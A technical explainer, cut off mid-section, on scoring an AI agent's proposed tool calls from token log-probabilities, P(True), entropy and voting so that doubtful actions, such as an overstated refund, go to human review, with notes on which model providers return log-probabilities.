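# Validating AI agents' decisions with token probabilities and voting

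## Token probabilities, confidence and the check on an agent's decision

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before it writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. An AI agent is a language model that can also send commands to other software, read the results and continue until the task is finished. Some of its actions are hard to undo, so the people who run agents want to check a proposed action before the agent takes it. One kind of check turns token probabilities into a confidence score, a single number meant to track the chance that the proposed action is right. In another, several models, or several attempts by the same model, vote on the action. The two can be combined by giving more weight to votes with higher confidence scores.

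### What an agent proposes

Agents act mostly through tool calls. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes how these work. The developer sends the model a request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model may reply with a tool call, which is only text giving the tool's name and its arguments in JSON, a standard data format. The developer's application reads this text, runs the tool's code and sends the result back to the model. A check on the agent's decision belongs after the model writes the call and before the application runs the code.

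Suppose a customer-service agent has a tool called refund(order_id, amount). A customer writes that one of the two items in order A-1042 arrived broken. The order came to $84 and the broken item cost $48. The agent proposes refund("A-1042", 84). The refund is $36 too high, but the error isn't visible in the form of the call. The order exists and the amount is a number. OpenAI's strict mode, which forces every call to fit the tool's schema, would allow it.

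The payment system may well pay, too. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk whose refund tool pays out even if the agent never checked that the order was eligible, "exactly as a real payments API would". Mohammadi then planted six types of fault in correct runs. For four of them, the agent's final message to the customer was identical to the one in the correct run. A judge model that read only the customer's request and that final message flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct runs they came from just as often.

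The check has to evaluate the one action that the agent proposes, which may be a tool call with its arguments, a command, a label or a final answer. The operator can execute the action, send it to a person or reject it, and each choice has a different downside. Executing a wrong refund loses money, a review takes a few minutes of someone's time, and wrongly rejecting a refund leaves a customer with a broken item and no money back. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) describes a simple gate that commits calls with high scores and passes those with low scores to a human. The gate's reliability is limited by how well the scores distinguish correct calls from incorrect ones.

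### From logits to log-probabilities

At each position in the text, the model's network produces a real number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative and need not add up to anything. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The system can then always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling).

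Temperature is a setting that divides every logit before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 and the probability of "that" falls to 0.02. At a temperature of 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. Temperature changes how confident the model looks without changing the order of the words, so a token probability of 0.59 means little unless the reader knows which temperature, if any, was applied.

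Software usually reports the natural logarithm of a token's probability, called the log-probability or logprob. A token with probability 1 has a logprob of 0, and less likely tokens have more negative values: about −0.82 for a probability of 0.44, and about −2.5 for 0.08. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. This product soon becomes too small to handle as the text gets longer, so it is easier to add the logprobs.

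Suppose the refund call is eleven tokens long. The format almost completely determines ten of them, and each of those has probability 0.99. The token for the amount has probability 0.60. The whole call has probability 0.99¹⁰ × 0.60, or about 0.54, and a total logprob of about −0.61. About five sixths of that total comes from the amount. A call of a hundred tokens at 0.99 each would score lower, about 0.37, even though none of its tokens is doubtful. Condensing a call's list of logprobs into one fair number therefore takes some thought. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) write the list for the action at step t as (ℓ_t,1, …, ℓ_t,m), with one logprob for each of its m tokens. Every score based on token probabilities is computed from this list.

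### Likely text, right decisions and stated confidence

People use "confidence" to mean the probability a model assigns to a text, the probability that a decision is right, or a number that the model writes down. Many of the problems with these checks come from confusing these three meanings.

The probability of a text measures how expected the wording is, given what came before. Aboulalaâ (2026) writes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, "High probability therefore means typical, not correct." Training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in a body of text, and nothing in that objective checks the text against the world. In the refund example, if most refunds in similar conversations cover the whole order, the model may well give 84, the full amount, a higher probability than 48, the right one. Zhao and colleagues found that in real tool calls, a generic or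 default value can be more probable than the unusual value that the request needs. On some kinds of task, the more probable calls were wrong more often.

Wording causes a second distortion, which understates the model's confidence in right decisions. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) explains that the probability of a string depends both on how likely the message is and on how the writer expresses it. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which share one meaning and divide its probability among them. A refund can likewise be written as 48 or 48.00, and each spelling can look doubtful even when the model puts nearly all its probability on the right amount.

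An operator needs to know the probability that a decision is right, which is different from a token probability. It is the share of similar decisions that turn out to be correct. The operator can't get this directly from the model and has to estimate it from past decisions that someone has marked right or wrong. The estimate holds only as long as new decisions resemble the old ones.

Stated confidence is the figure a model writes, such as "95%", when the developer asks how sure it is. This figure is generated text, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can have good token probabilities and poor stated confidence, or the reverse. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared the two measures in four models. Stated confidence predicted whether the model would later commit to its answer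 or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. With token logprobs, after a correction to their scale, the two predictions were closely aligned. When an agent writes "95%" for a refund decision, the figure may therefore be a good predictor of whether the agent will go ahead but a poor predictor of whether the refund is right.

### Measuring a score

Calibration and discrimination are separate qualities of a score. A score is well calibrated if it matches how often decisions are right, so about 80% of the decisions that score 0.8 should be right. It discriminates well if right decisions score higher than wrong ones, whatever the scale of the numbers.

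The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts decisions into bins by score, finds the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the decisions. Suppose the refund agent makes 100 decisions. Sixty score 0.95, and 48 of those are right, so accuracy is 0.80 and the gap is 0.15. The other forty score 0.70, and 28 of those are right, so accuracy is 0.70 and the gap is zero. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

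The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each decision's score and its outcome, which is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. A right decision scored at 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the total, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. For the hundred refunds, the Brier score is 0.194.

AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right decision scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Of the decisions on the hundred refunds, 76 are right and 24 are wrong, and half of the wrong ones have the high score of 0.95. The AUROC is 0.57, only slightly better than guessing.

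Two other ways of scoring the same hundred decisions show how far the measures can part company.

| Score given to the 100 decisions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to sixty, 0.70 to forty | 0.09 | 0.194 | 0.57 |
| 0.76 to every decision | 0 | 0.182 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 to the right ones, 0.20 to the wrong ones | 0.58 | 0.382 | 1.00 |

The middle row gives every decision the same score, the overall share of correct decisions (the base rate). These scores are perfectly calibrated but useless as a gate, because any threshold either accepts all the refunds or stops all of them. The scores in the bottom row are terribly calibrated, yet a threshold of 0.25 would execute all 76 correct refunds and stop all 24 wrong ones. An operator who read those scores as probabilities and set the threshold at 0.9 would send every refund to review.

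The useless constant also beats the first score on the Brier measure, where lower is better. In a decomposition that Murphy published in 1973, and which Lin and colleagues describe, the Brier score equals a calibration penalty, minus a reward for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on the base rate. For the first score, that is 0.0135 − 0.0024 + 0.1824 = 0.1935. Its overconfidence at 0.95 adds more to the total than its weak separation of cases subtracts. The first two terms are zero for the constant, so its Brier score is 0.1824.

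This happens with real scores as well. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, tested one likelihood-based score on true and false statements translated into eight languages. In Hindi the score had an ECE of 0.060 and an AUROC of 0.58. In English its ECE was much worse, at 0.158, but its AUROC was much better, at 0.78. Choosing by ECE alone would therefore favor Hindi, where the score barely separates true statements from false ones.

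Lin and colleagues list several weaknesses of these measures. The ECE depends on the number and width of the bins, sometimes enough to change which method ranks first. Output length can distort AUROC. If long outputs are both less probable and more often wrong, a score that tracks only length will seem to predict errors. Most of the measures also need a right-or-wrong label for each decision, which is often missing in the middle of an agent's run.

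Coverage is the share of decisions that the system accepts automatically, so it determines how many the operator has to review. With a threshold of 0.9, the first score in the table gives a coverage of 60%. Of the refunds the system executes, 80% are right, against 76% with no check, which is a small gain for sending forty refunds to a person. Zhao and colleagues report larger gains from better scores. At 50% coverage, accuracy among accepted calls rose by 0.05 on one set of tool calls and by 0.16 on another. Where the researchers had corrupted exactly one call in each run, it rose by between 0.22 and 0.30.

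These measures also quantify the difference between stated confidence and token probabilities. Zhao and colleagues asked one model, Qwen3-32B, to judge proposed actions, and changed only whether they read its judgment as a written number from 0 to 100 or as the token probability of its verdict. The second method is related to P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" or "yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. Using the token probability instead of the written number raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets. Because both methods used the same model, the gain cannot be due to a more capable model.

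Other comparisons show a smaller gap between token probabilities and stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues compared agents' stated confidence with the average logprob of their last step. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the token score did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.699 against 0.655. On the much harder HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), it did slightly worse, at 0.604 against 0.614, and both scores had an ECE above 0.65. Raw scores that far from actual accuracy can't be used to set a threshold. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) adds that earlier studies disagree about which signal is better, and that the result can depend on how the comparison is measured, even for identical answers.

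### Adding a vote

Majority voting asks several voters to propose an action or judge one already proposed, then takes the most frequent answer. The voters can be different models or repeated samples from one model, a method known as self-consistency. If three of five samples propose a refund of 48 and two propose 84, the system refunds 48. The method relies on correct voters agreeing and mistaken voters giving different answers, so it fails when the voters make the same mistake. Repeated samples are often too alike to help. Zhao and colleagues tested two commercial models and found that 94% to 96% of resampled calls were identical. Mohammadi took a majority of three samples from a judge that checked every step of a run. The majority vote caught 84.3% of the planted faults, against 85.7% for a single pass by the same model, and cost more.

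Anyone building a check for the refund agent therefore needs to know whether the score is any good and whether more voters help.

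## Turning token probabilities into one score for a decision

There are several standard ways to reduce a call's list of log-probabilities to one score, and they can disagree widely about the same call.

Suppose the refund call is 20 tokens long. Sixteen of them are formatting, such as brackets, quotation marks and argument names, and each has probability 0.999. The tool name has probability 0.98, and the two tokens of the order number have 0.99 and 0.97. The amount, 84, is wrong, and it is the only doubtful token, with probability 0.55.

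### Joint, average and minimum probability

The joint probability is the product of all m token probabilities:

P = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_m = exp(ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_m)

The product of the token probabilities is the chance that the model, sampling at temperature 1, would write exactly this call. For the refund, it is about 0.51.

The length-normalised probability offsets the joint probability's penalty on long calls by taking the m-th root, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

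P^(1/m) = exp((ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_m) / m)

Averaging the token probabilities makes texts of different lengths comparable. For the refund call, the average is 0.967, which looks close to certainty because the 16 formatting tokens hide the doubt about the amount. The average over only the four content tokens (the tool name, the order number and the amount) is 0.85.

The minimum token probability is the lowest value in the list, here 0.55. *Functional Entropy* (2026), which applies these scores to code written by models, gives the rationale that one low-confidence token may be enough to make the whole output unreliable. A reviewer can also use the minimum to find where to look.

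The table below shows how two changes affect the scores. In the first, the model's probability for the refund amount rises from 0.55 to 0.95. In the second, that probability stays at 0.55, but the tool also requires a written reason for the refund, so the agent adds 20 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each.

| Score | Amount at 0.55 | Amount at 0.95 | Amount at 0.55, plus a written reason |
|---|---|---|---|
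| Joint probability | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Geometric mean, all tokens | 0.967 | 0.994 | 0.933 |
| Geometric mean, four content tokens | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Minimum | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The mean over all tokens changes by less than 0.03 when the amount goes from doubtful to nearly certain. A threshold would have to fall within that gap, but the harmless explanation changes the mean by more than the gap's width. The explanation affects the joint probability even more, lowering it to 0.06 although the amount is no more doubtful than before. The minimum doesn't change in this example, but it would if the explanation contained an unusual word with a probability of 0.2.

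Ye, Aichberger and colleagues compared these scores on real tool calls in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026). They gave eight open models 1,000 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with a known correct call for each request. Some requests offered one function and others several, and some needed more than one call. The researchers checked each model's greedy answer against the correct call and measured how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones. Across all requests, the average AUROC was 0.76 for the joint probability, 0.72 for the minimum and 0.71 for the mean log-probability.

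The joint probability, which penalises length, did best, but some of its lead probably comes from length itself. Ye and colleagues also tested a score that only counts tokens, and it reached an AUROC of 0.61 on the same requests, which means that longer answers were more often wrong. On the mix of tasks where the token count worked best, with an AUROC of 0.64, the joint probability beat the mean by 0.06. On a task where the token count was no better than chance, the mean led by 0.01. When the researchers added requests that none of the available functions could satisfy, the token count's AUROC fell to 0.49 on the full mix and the joint probability's lead shrank to 0.01. The joint probability is therefore unlikely to offer much advantage to an operator whose longer calls are no riskier than the short ones.

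All eight models had 12 billion parameters or fewer, so the ranking may differ for the much larger models behind most commercial agents.

### Entropy and margin

The scores so far use only the tokens that the model wrote. Entropy also uses the alternatives, and measures how widely the model spread its probability at one position:

H_j = −Σ_v p_j(v) ln p_j(v)

Here p_j(v) is the probability of token v at position j. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. The margin is the gap between the two most probable tokens at a position:

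M_j = p_j(best) − p_j(second best)

Margin and entropy can disagree about which call is more doubtful. Suppose again that 84 has a probability of 0.55. If 48 has 0.40 and some third amount has 0.05, the margin is 0.15 and the entropy is 0.85. If nine other amounts have 0.05 each, the margin is 0.50 and the entropy is 1.68. The first call is therefore more doubtful by margin but less doubtful by entropy. For a refund, the margin seems more useful, since a close contest between 84 and 48 is the choice between refunding the order and refunding the broken item, and the reviewer could look at both amounts.

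Both measures describe a single token position, so scoring the whole call requires combining them across positions. *Functional Entropy* averages the margin over all positions. For entropy, it uses only the K most probable tokens at each position, rescales the result so that 1 means certainty, and then takes either the average or the lowest score across positions. Formatting tokens dilute both averages, as they do the mean probability, because they have almost no entropy and a margin close to 1.

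Exact entropy also takes more computation, since it needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) avoided it for this reason in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*. Their training method, AXPO, finds questions on which all of an agent's attempts with tools have failed, keeps the reasoning from a failed attempt and samples new tool calls from that point. It starts with the attempts whose tool-call tokens had the lowest mean probability. The software that generates the text reports these probabilities with almost no extra computation, while exact entropy would have required another pass through the model.

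To check the shortcut, Kang and colleagues compared the two measures on the tool-call tokens of failed attempts. Entropy rose as mean probability fell, with a Pearson correlation of 0.843 and a rank correlation of 0.835. Each data point was the average for one training step, so the two measures could still rank individual calls differently. Mean probability was useful for choosing which attempts to retry, since average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 53.9% to 51.0% when the researchers chose at random instead.

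### Adding up different spellings

Some decisions are a single label, such as "approve" or "escalate". A model can often write the same label with several different tokens, for example with a capital letter or with a space in front, and each has its own probability. The probability of the label is their sum:

P(a) = Σ exp(ℓ_t), over all tokens t that count as label a

If "approve" has a probability of 0.52, the version with a leading space has 0.23 and the capitalised version has 0.08, the label's total probability is 0.83. A program that looked up only the first version would record 0.52 and might send a fairly confident decision to review.

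*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for estimating how often an AI assistant will pick a particular answer to an exam question. It also covers providers that return only the few most probable tokens. A spelling missing from the list can count as zero, which makes the sum an underestimate and therefore a cautious score, as long as the provider reports the original probabilities. If the provider has rescaled the listed probabilities to add up to 1, the sum may be too high, so Braun and colleagues instead ask the question repeatedly and count the answers.

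It is impractical to list every way of writing a whole tool call. Semantic entropy gets around this by sampling. The model writes the call several times, software groups the samples that mean the same thing, and the score is the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c)

P(c) is the share of samples in group c, or the total probability of the samples in it. Suppose that, of ten samples, four give a refund of 48, two give 48.00 and four give 84. The entropy is 1.05 if these are treated as three different texts. Grouping them by meaning gives shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and an entropy of 0.67, which reflects only the disagreement about the amount.

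On the function-calling benchmark, Ye and colleagues drew ten samples for each request. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.68 for predictive entropy, which skips the grouping, and 0.76 for the joint probability of a single call. A common way to group prose answers uses a language model to judge whether two answers imply each other, but it worked badly on function calls. The researchers got consistently better results by parsing each call as code, so that spacing and the order of arguments made no difference. Even then, they found no clear advantage for semantic entropy over the single-call score.

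Semantic entropy also depends on the samples being different. Zhao and colleagues resampled two commercial models whose calls hardly ever varied, so semantic entropy would often be zero for those models, whether the call was right or wrong. Kang and colleagues saw more variety in the smaller models they trained, where 16 new samples from the same fixed reasoning produced tool calls with about three distinct meanings on average. An operator can find out which case applies by resampling a few dozen past calls before building anything.

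### P(True)

The scores above all measure how probable a piece of text is. P(True) comes from a separate question about whether the answer is correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced it at the AI company Anthropic. Their prompt repeats the original question, adds a proposed answer and asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. The software then reads the probability of each option at the next position, without needing the model to write anything. A common form of the score is:

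P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Dividing by the sum leaves out any probability that went to other tokens. For the refund agent, the prompt would contain the customer's message, the order details and the proposed call. If option A had a probability of 0.30 and option B 0.60, P(True) would be 0.30/0.90, or about 0.33. P(True) can be this low even when 84 was the most probable amount, because the model is now judging whether the call matches the request. The new question also removes the problem of wording, since the answer is a single token.

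Kadavath and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, math problems and programming. Self-evaluation nearly always improved with model size, and for the largest models, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than answers in general. Without examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding solved examples improved calibration and, to a lesser extent, AUROC.

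Another change was to show the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. This improved the scores significantly on tasks with short answers but helped less with math solutions and code. A refund amount is more like a short answer, so an operator could include a few alternative calls in the prompt.

The main worry about P(True) is that the model is grading its own work. Kadavath and colleagues found that models tend to rate their own samples as plausible, and that models of every size could judge the samples of smaller models more easily. The operator can also put the question to a second model, which helps when the agent doesn't expose its probabilities.

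P(True) adds little computation. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) appended a prompt of about 20 tokens to each finished response and read the probability of the single token "1", which meant correct. The model didn't need to reprocess the preceding text, which was usually hundreds of tokens long.

The same study also tested whether a score can separate right and wrong answers to the same question, which an operator needs when choosing between several candidate calls for one request. This is harder than separating easy questions from hard ones. The test paired each right answer with each wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the right one scored higher. Averaged over nine models and four sets of reasoning problems, this happened 62.3% of the time with P(True), 59.0% with the length-normalised probability of the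 response, and 56.1% with stated confidence from 0 to 100. Guessing would give 50%, so none of these is a strong signal for choosing between candidates.

The order was different on the function-calling benchmark, where P(True) had an AUROC of 0.68 and the joint probability 0.76. One possible reason is that a function call is short and mostly fixed, so its probability depends on a few meaningful choices, while the reasoning problems called for long responses with many choices of wording that don't affect the answer. Another is that the models in the function-calling study were small, and larger models are better at judging answers. P(True) may well do better than these figures suggest for a large model checking a complicated request, but an operator would have to test that on their own calls.

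### Which tokens to count

Every score except P(True) requires choosing which part of the output to include: the tool name, the argument values, the first few tokens or the whole text.

The narrowest choice is to score only the tool name. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) does this to speed up agents. While the agent is still reasoning, SPORK starts a parallel copy of the same model and forces it to write its next tool call immediately. The confidence score is the lowest probability among the tokens of the tool name, excluding the opening quotation mark, which is always highly probable and so carries no information. If this score is high enough, SPORK runs the tool early, so that the result is ready when the agent finishes reasoning.

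On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, the mean probability of the tool name was 0.90 when the early prediction was correct and 0.46 when it was not. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer-service work, the same model ran with reasoning turned off, and the mean was about 0.979 whether or not the prediction was correct. Bai and colleagues suggest that without reasoning, the model picks the tool by reflex at the first token. The refund agent's work is much more like tau2-bench than GAIA, so this score may not distinguish its correct tool choices from its incorrect ones.

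In this result, "correct" means that the early prediction matched the call the agent went on to make, which may have been the wrong call for the task. With a threshold of 0.90 on 997 early predictions from GAIA, 88% of those that passed were correct, and the gate rejected no correct ones. But the researchers chose the threshold using those same predictions. The gate also rejected 77% of the predictions, which would mean that at least 77% named the wrong tool. This is hard to reconcile with the 98.3% accuracy on tool names that the paper reports elsewhere for GAIA.

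A high probability for the tool name also doesn't show that the arguments are right. On GAIA, the early predictions made at the start of the agent's reasoning got the tool name right 98.3% of the time but all the arguments right only 7.6% of the time. SPORK therefore uses an early result only if the whole call matches the agent's final one, and the only tools it runs early are those that read data without changing anything. In the refund example, the tool name has a probability of 0.98, but the amount is wrong.

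The mistakes that lose money are usually in the argument values. An operator can compute a joint probability for each argument, here about 0.96 for the order number and 0.55 for the amount, and set a stricter threshold for the amount. Ye and colleagues tested a related idea by leaving out tokens that don't affect a call's meaning. This barely changed how well the scores ranked right calls above wrong ones, but it improved the calibration of the joint probability. One plausible reason is that models sometimes spread probability across different spacings or argument orders, which lowers the score without making the call worse.

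The case for using the first few tokens comes from a study of written arguments. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had two GPT-4o-mini agents argue about student essays. For each trait in a grading rubric, an Advocate described the essay's strengths and a Skeptic described its weaknesses. A judge, GPT-5-mini, graded each argument from 1 to 3 on following instructions, justifying claims and citing evidence, and flagged critical failures such as invented evidence. They computed the mean, median, minimum, maximum, spread and slope of the token log-probabilities over different stretches of each argument and compared them with the judge's verdicts.

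The early tokens were usually the most informative. Log-probabilities differed most between arguments in the first few tokens, then followed a similar pattern. In one set of essays, the highest log-probability among the Advocate's first three tokens predicted critical failures with an AUROC of 0.849. In the other set, the best early measure reached 0.759. The Skeptic's best figures were 0.638 and 0.630. Many of the Skeptic's failures were breaches of procedure, such as commenting on the placeholders that replace names in the essays, and these showed little in the probabilities.

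The link to the judge's grades was weaker. The range of log-probabilities in the first three tokens had a rank correlation of 0.320 with the Advocate's total grade in one set of essays and about 0.2 with the Skeptic's in both sets. For the Advocate in the other set, the median over the whole argument was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.379. The researchers reported only the best few of dozens of measures for each target, which tends to make those measures look more predictive than they are. The judge also gave top marks to most of the arguments. Two sets of essays and one family of models are too little evidence to treat early confidence as a general signal of reasoning quality, which is how *The First Tokens Matter*, a conference version of the study, presents it.

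The finding doesn't obviously apply to tool calls, because a call in JSON always opens with the same brackets and quotation marks, while an argument in prose can open in many ways.

*MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a related essay-scoring system, uses only the probability of the first token of an agent's message as the agent's confidence, and shows this number to the judge next to the argument. The researchers chose the first token because averages over the whole message were sensitive to its length and, in early trials, fell into a range too narrow to be of much use to the judge, like the 0.967 and 0.994 of the refund call. But the first token may be a word like "As", whose probability depends heavily on style. The published comparisons remove the debate or the graded example essays that the judge consults, but never the confidence values alone, so they don't show whether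 those values helped.

The broadest choice is to score the whole text, which can include the reasoning before a call. Taubenfeld and colleagues scored the reasoning and answer together. For a tool call, this adds hundreds of tokens in which the model could have chosen different words without changing the action, so the tokens for the amount barely affect the average. Scoring the call by itself makes more sense. The reasoning still influences that score, because the probability of every token in the call depends on the text before it.

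For the refund agent, a reasonable starting score is the lowest probability among the argument values, with the joint probability of the call as a second score to test on past decisions. Neither can catch a wrong amount if the model gives it a probability of 0.99. P(True) might catch it, because it comes from asking the model a new question.

| Score | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
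|---|---|---|---|
| Joint probability | Doubt anywhere in the call | Safe long calls look doubtful | Nothing beyond the log-probabilities |
| Length-normalised probability | Doubt spread over many tokens | One doubtful value among many formatting tokens | Nothing beyond the log-probabilities |
| Minimum token probability | A single doubtful value, and its position | Harmless word choices look like doubt | Nothing beyond the log-probabilities |
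| Entropy | Probability spread over many alternatives | A close contest between two values can look mild | The top few tokens at each position, or the full vocabulary for an exact figure |
| Margin | A close contest between two values | Many weak rivals | The two most probable tokens at each position |
| Label probability, summed over spellings | Confidence split between spellings | Spellings missing from the provider's list | The top few tokens at one position |
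| Semantic entropy | Samples that disagree in meaning | Mistakes that the model repeats in every sample | Several more samples (ten in Ye and colleagues' test) and a way to group them |
| P(True) | Some errors that looked probable when the model wrote them | Errors that the model also accepts on review | A short extra prompt and one more token |
| Tool-name probability | Doubt about which tool to use | Every error in the arguments | Nothing beyond the log-probabilities |
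| First-token measures | Some serious failures in written arguments | Errors in calls that always open the same way | Nothing beyond the log-probabilities |

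## Getting the probabilities when the agent's model hides them

Most of the scores in the previous section use the log-probabilities of the agent's own call, but by the autumn of 2026 several of the strongest commercial models didn't return any. An operator who uses one of those models can give the proposed call to a second model that does return log-probabilities, and compute a score from those.

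### What each provider returns

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) compared 18 models as judges of written text and reported which families returned log-probabilities. As of September 2026, Anthropic's Claude models had never returned them.

Google added log-probabilities to its Gemini models in July 2025 and has since withdrawn them from the newer ones. At the launch, Dong (2025) suggested in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* that a program could accept a label only if its probability was above, say, 90%, and send it to a person if the two most likely labels were close. Later, in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users of the Gemini 3 and 3.1 previews reported that their requests had begun failing with an error that day. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest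 Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and was told that the 3-series models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them for J_Kvt, although a user in the other thread had lost them on 2.5 as well.

OpenAI's rule depends on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much hidden reasoning the model writes before it answers. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove any request for log-probabilities unless the effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so an operator can't get log-probabilities from those two. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the same restriction for Astra at its release on September 3, 2026.

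| Models | Log-probabilities | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Never returned | September 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Returned at launch, with one later report of a stop | July 2025 |
| Gemini 3-series | Withdrawn | September 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | Returned | January 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | Returned with reasoning off, with some faults | March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Allowed only with reasoning off | Late October 2026 |
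| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available | Late October 2026 |

Neither company gives a reason. The reply on Google's forum says only that the restriction is intended, and OpenAI lists it as a step in moving to the new models. The older models that return log-probabilities are also being retired. According to OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion*, GPT-4.1 shuts down on January 14, 2027 and GPT-5.1 on April 1. An operator should send a test request to any model newer than those in the table, and set up an alert in case log-probabilities stop arriving.

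### Gaps in what comes back

A model that returns log-probabilities may still omit them for tool calls. OpenAI's Chat Completions interface has fields for the log-probabilities of message text and refusals, but none for those of a tool call. The newer Responses interface also attaches them to output text. If the agent proposes refund("A-1042", 84) as a tool call, the operator has no log-probabilities with which to score it.

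One way around this is to have the model write the call as ordinary text, which the application then parses. However, structured output, the option that forces the text to fit a schema, can remove the log-probabilities. *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a January 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, reported that GPT-5.1 returned nine log-probabilities for a plain reply and none for a reply with a schema, while GPT-4.1 returned them even with a schema. The operator of a GPT-5.1 agent would therefore have to drop the schema and reject any call that doesn't parse.

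Turning reasoning off changes the agent whose decisions the operator wants to check. In the SPORK tests described earlier, the probability of the tool name did not indicate whether the prediction was correct once reasoning was off. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traced the restriction back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

Entropy and margin also need the alternative tokens at each position. OpenAI returns at most 20, and sometimes fewer than the developer asked for. In early 2026, users in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported server errors from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 whenever they asked for two or more, though GPT-5.1 handled five. One of them later got 20 from GPT-5.4 but still none from GPT-5.4-mini. This fault would not have affected the joint and minimum probabilities, which use only the tokens the model wrote.

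OpenAI reports a log-probability of −9999.0 for any token outside the 20 most likely. If one token of a 20-token refund call has this value, the average log-probability is about −500, and both the joint probability and the geometric mean are effectively zero. The token's real probability could be as high as 1/21, or about 0.048, because 20 other tokens are at least as likely. The software can instead use the log-probability of the least likely token on the list, which is an upper limit on the real value, and mark the call for review.

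### Scoring the call with a second model

In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues at Amazon tested a substitute that needs nothing from the agent's provider. They ran a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, alongside the agent. The small model receives the same context, the tool's schema and the proposed call, and the software computes a confidence score from that model's token probabilities. It needs no extra training.

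The score describes the second model's probabilities, not the agent's. The agent's model may have split its probability almost evenly between 48 and 84, and the score would not show it. The method relies instead on the fact that any competent model will often assign a low probability to a call that fits the request badly.

The scorers were mostly Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-27B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. The agents were five models that the researchers did not name: two from a widely used closed family and three open-weight models from two other families. The researchers checked whether an action was right by running it or comparing it with a known answer, never by asking another model.

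They computed the score in four ways.

The **verdict** is P(True) with a second model as the judge and "YES" and "NO" as the two options. It is suited to catching calls that are wrong as a whole. It works through any chat service that returns log-probabilities for the text it writes, so a commercial model with reasoning turned off could be the judge.

**Teacher forcing** measures how likely the scorer would have been to write the agent's exact call. The software appends the call to the context and runs the scorer over both once, without generating text, to get the probability of each token in the call given everything before it. Zhao and colleagues count only the tokens in the argument values, so predictable brackets and argument names don't raise the score of a call with a doubtful amount. Chat services usually return probabilities only for text the model writes, so this method requires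 a model that the operator hosts or a service that scores supplied text.

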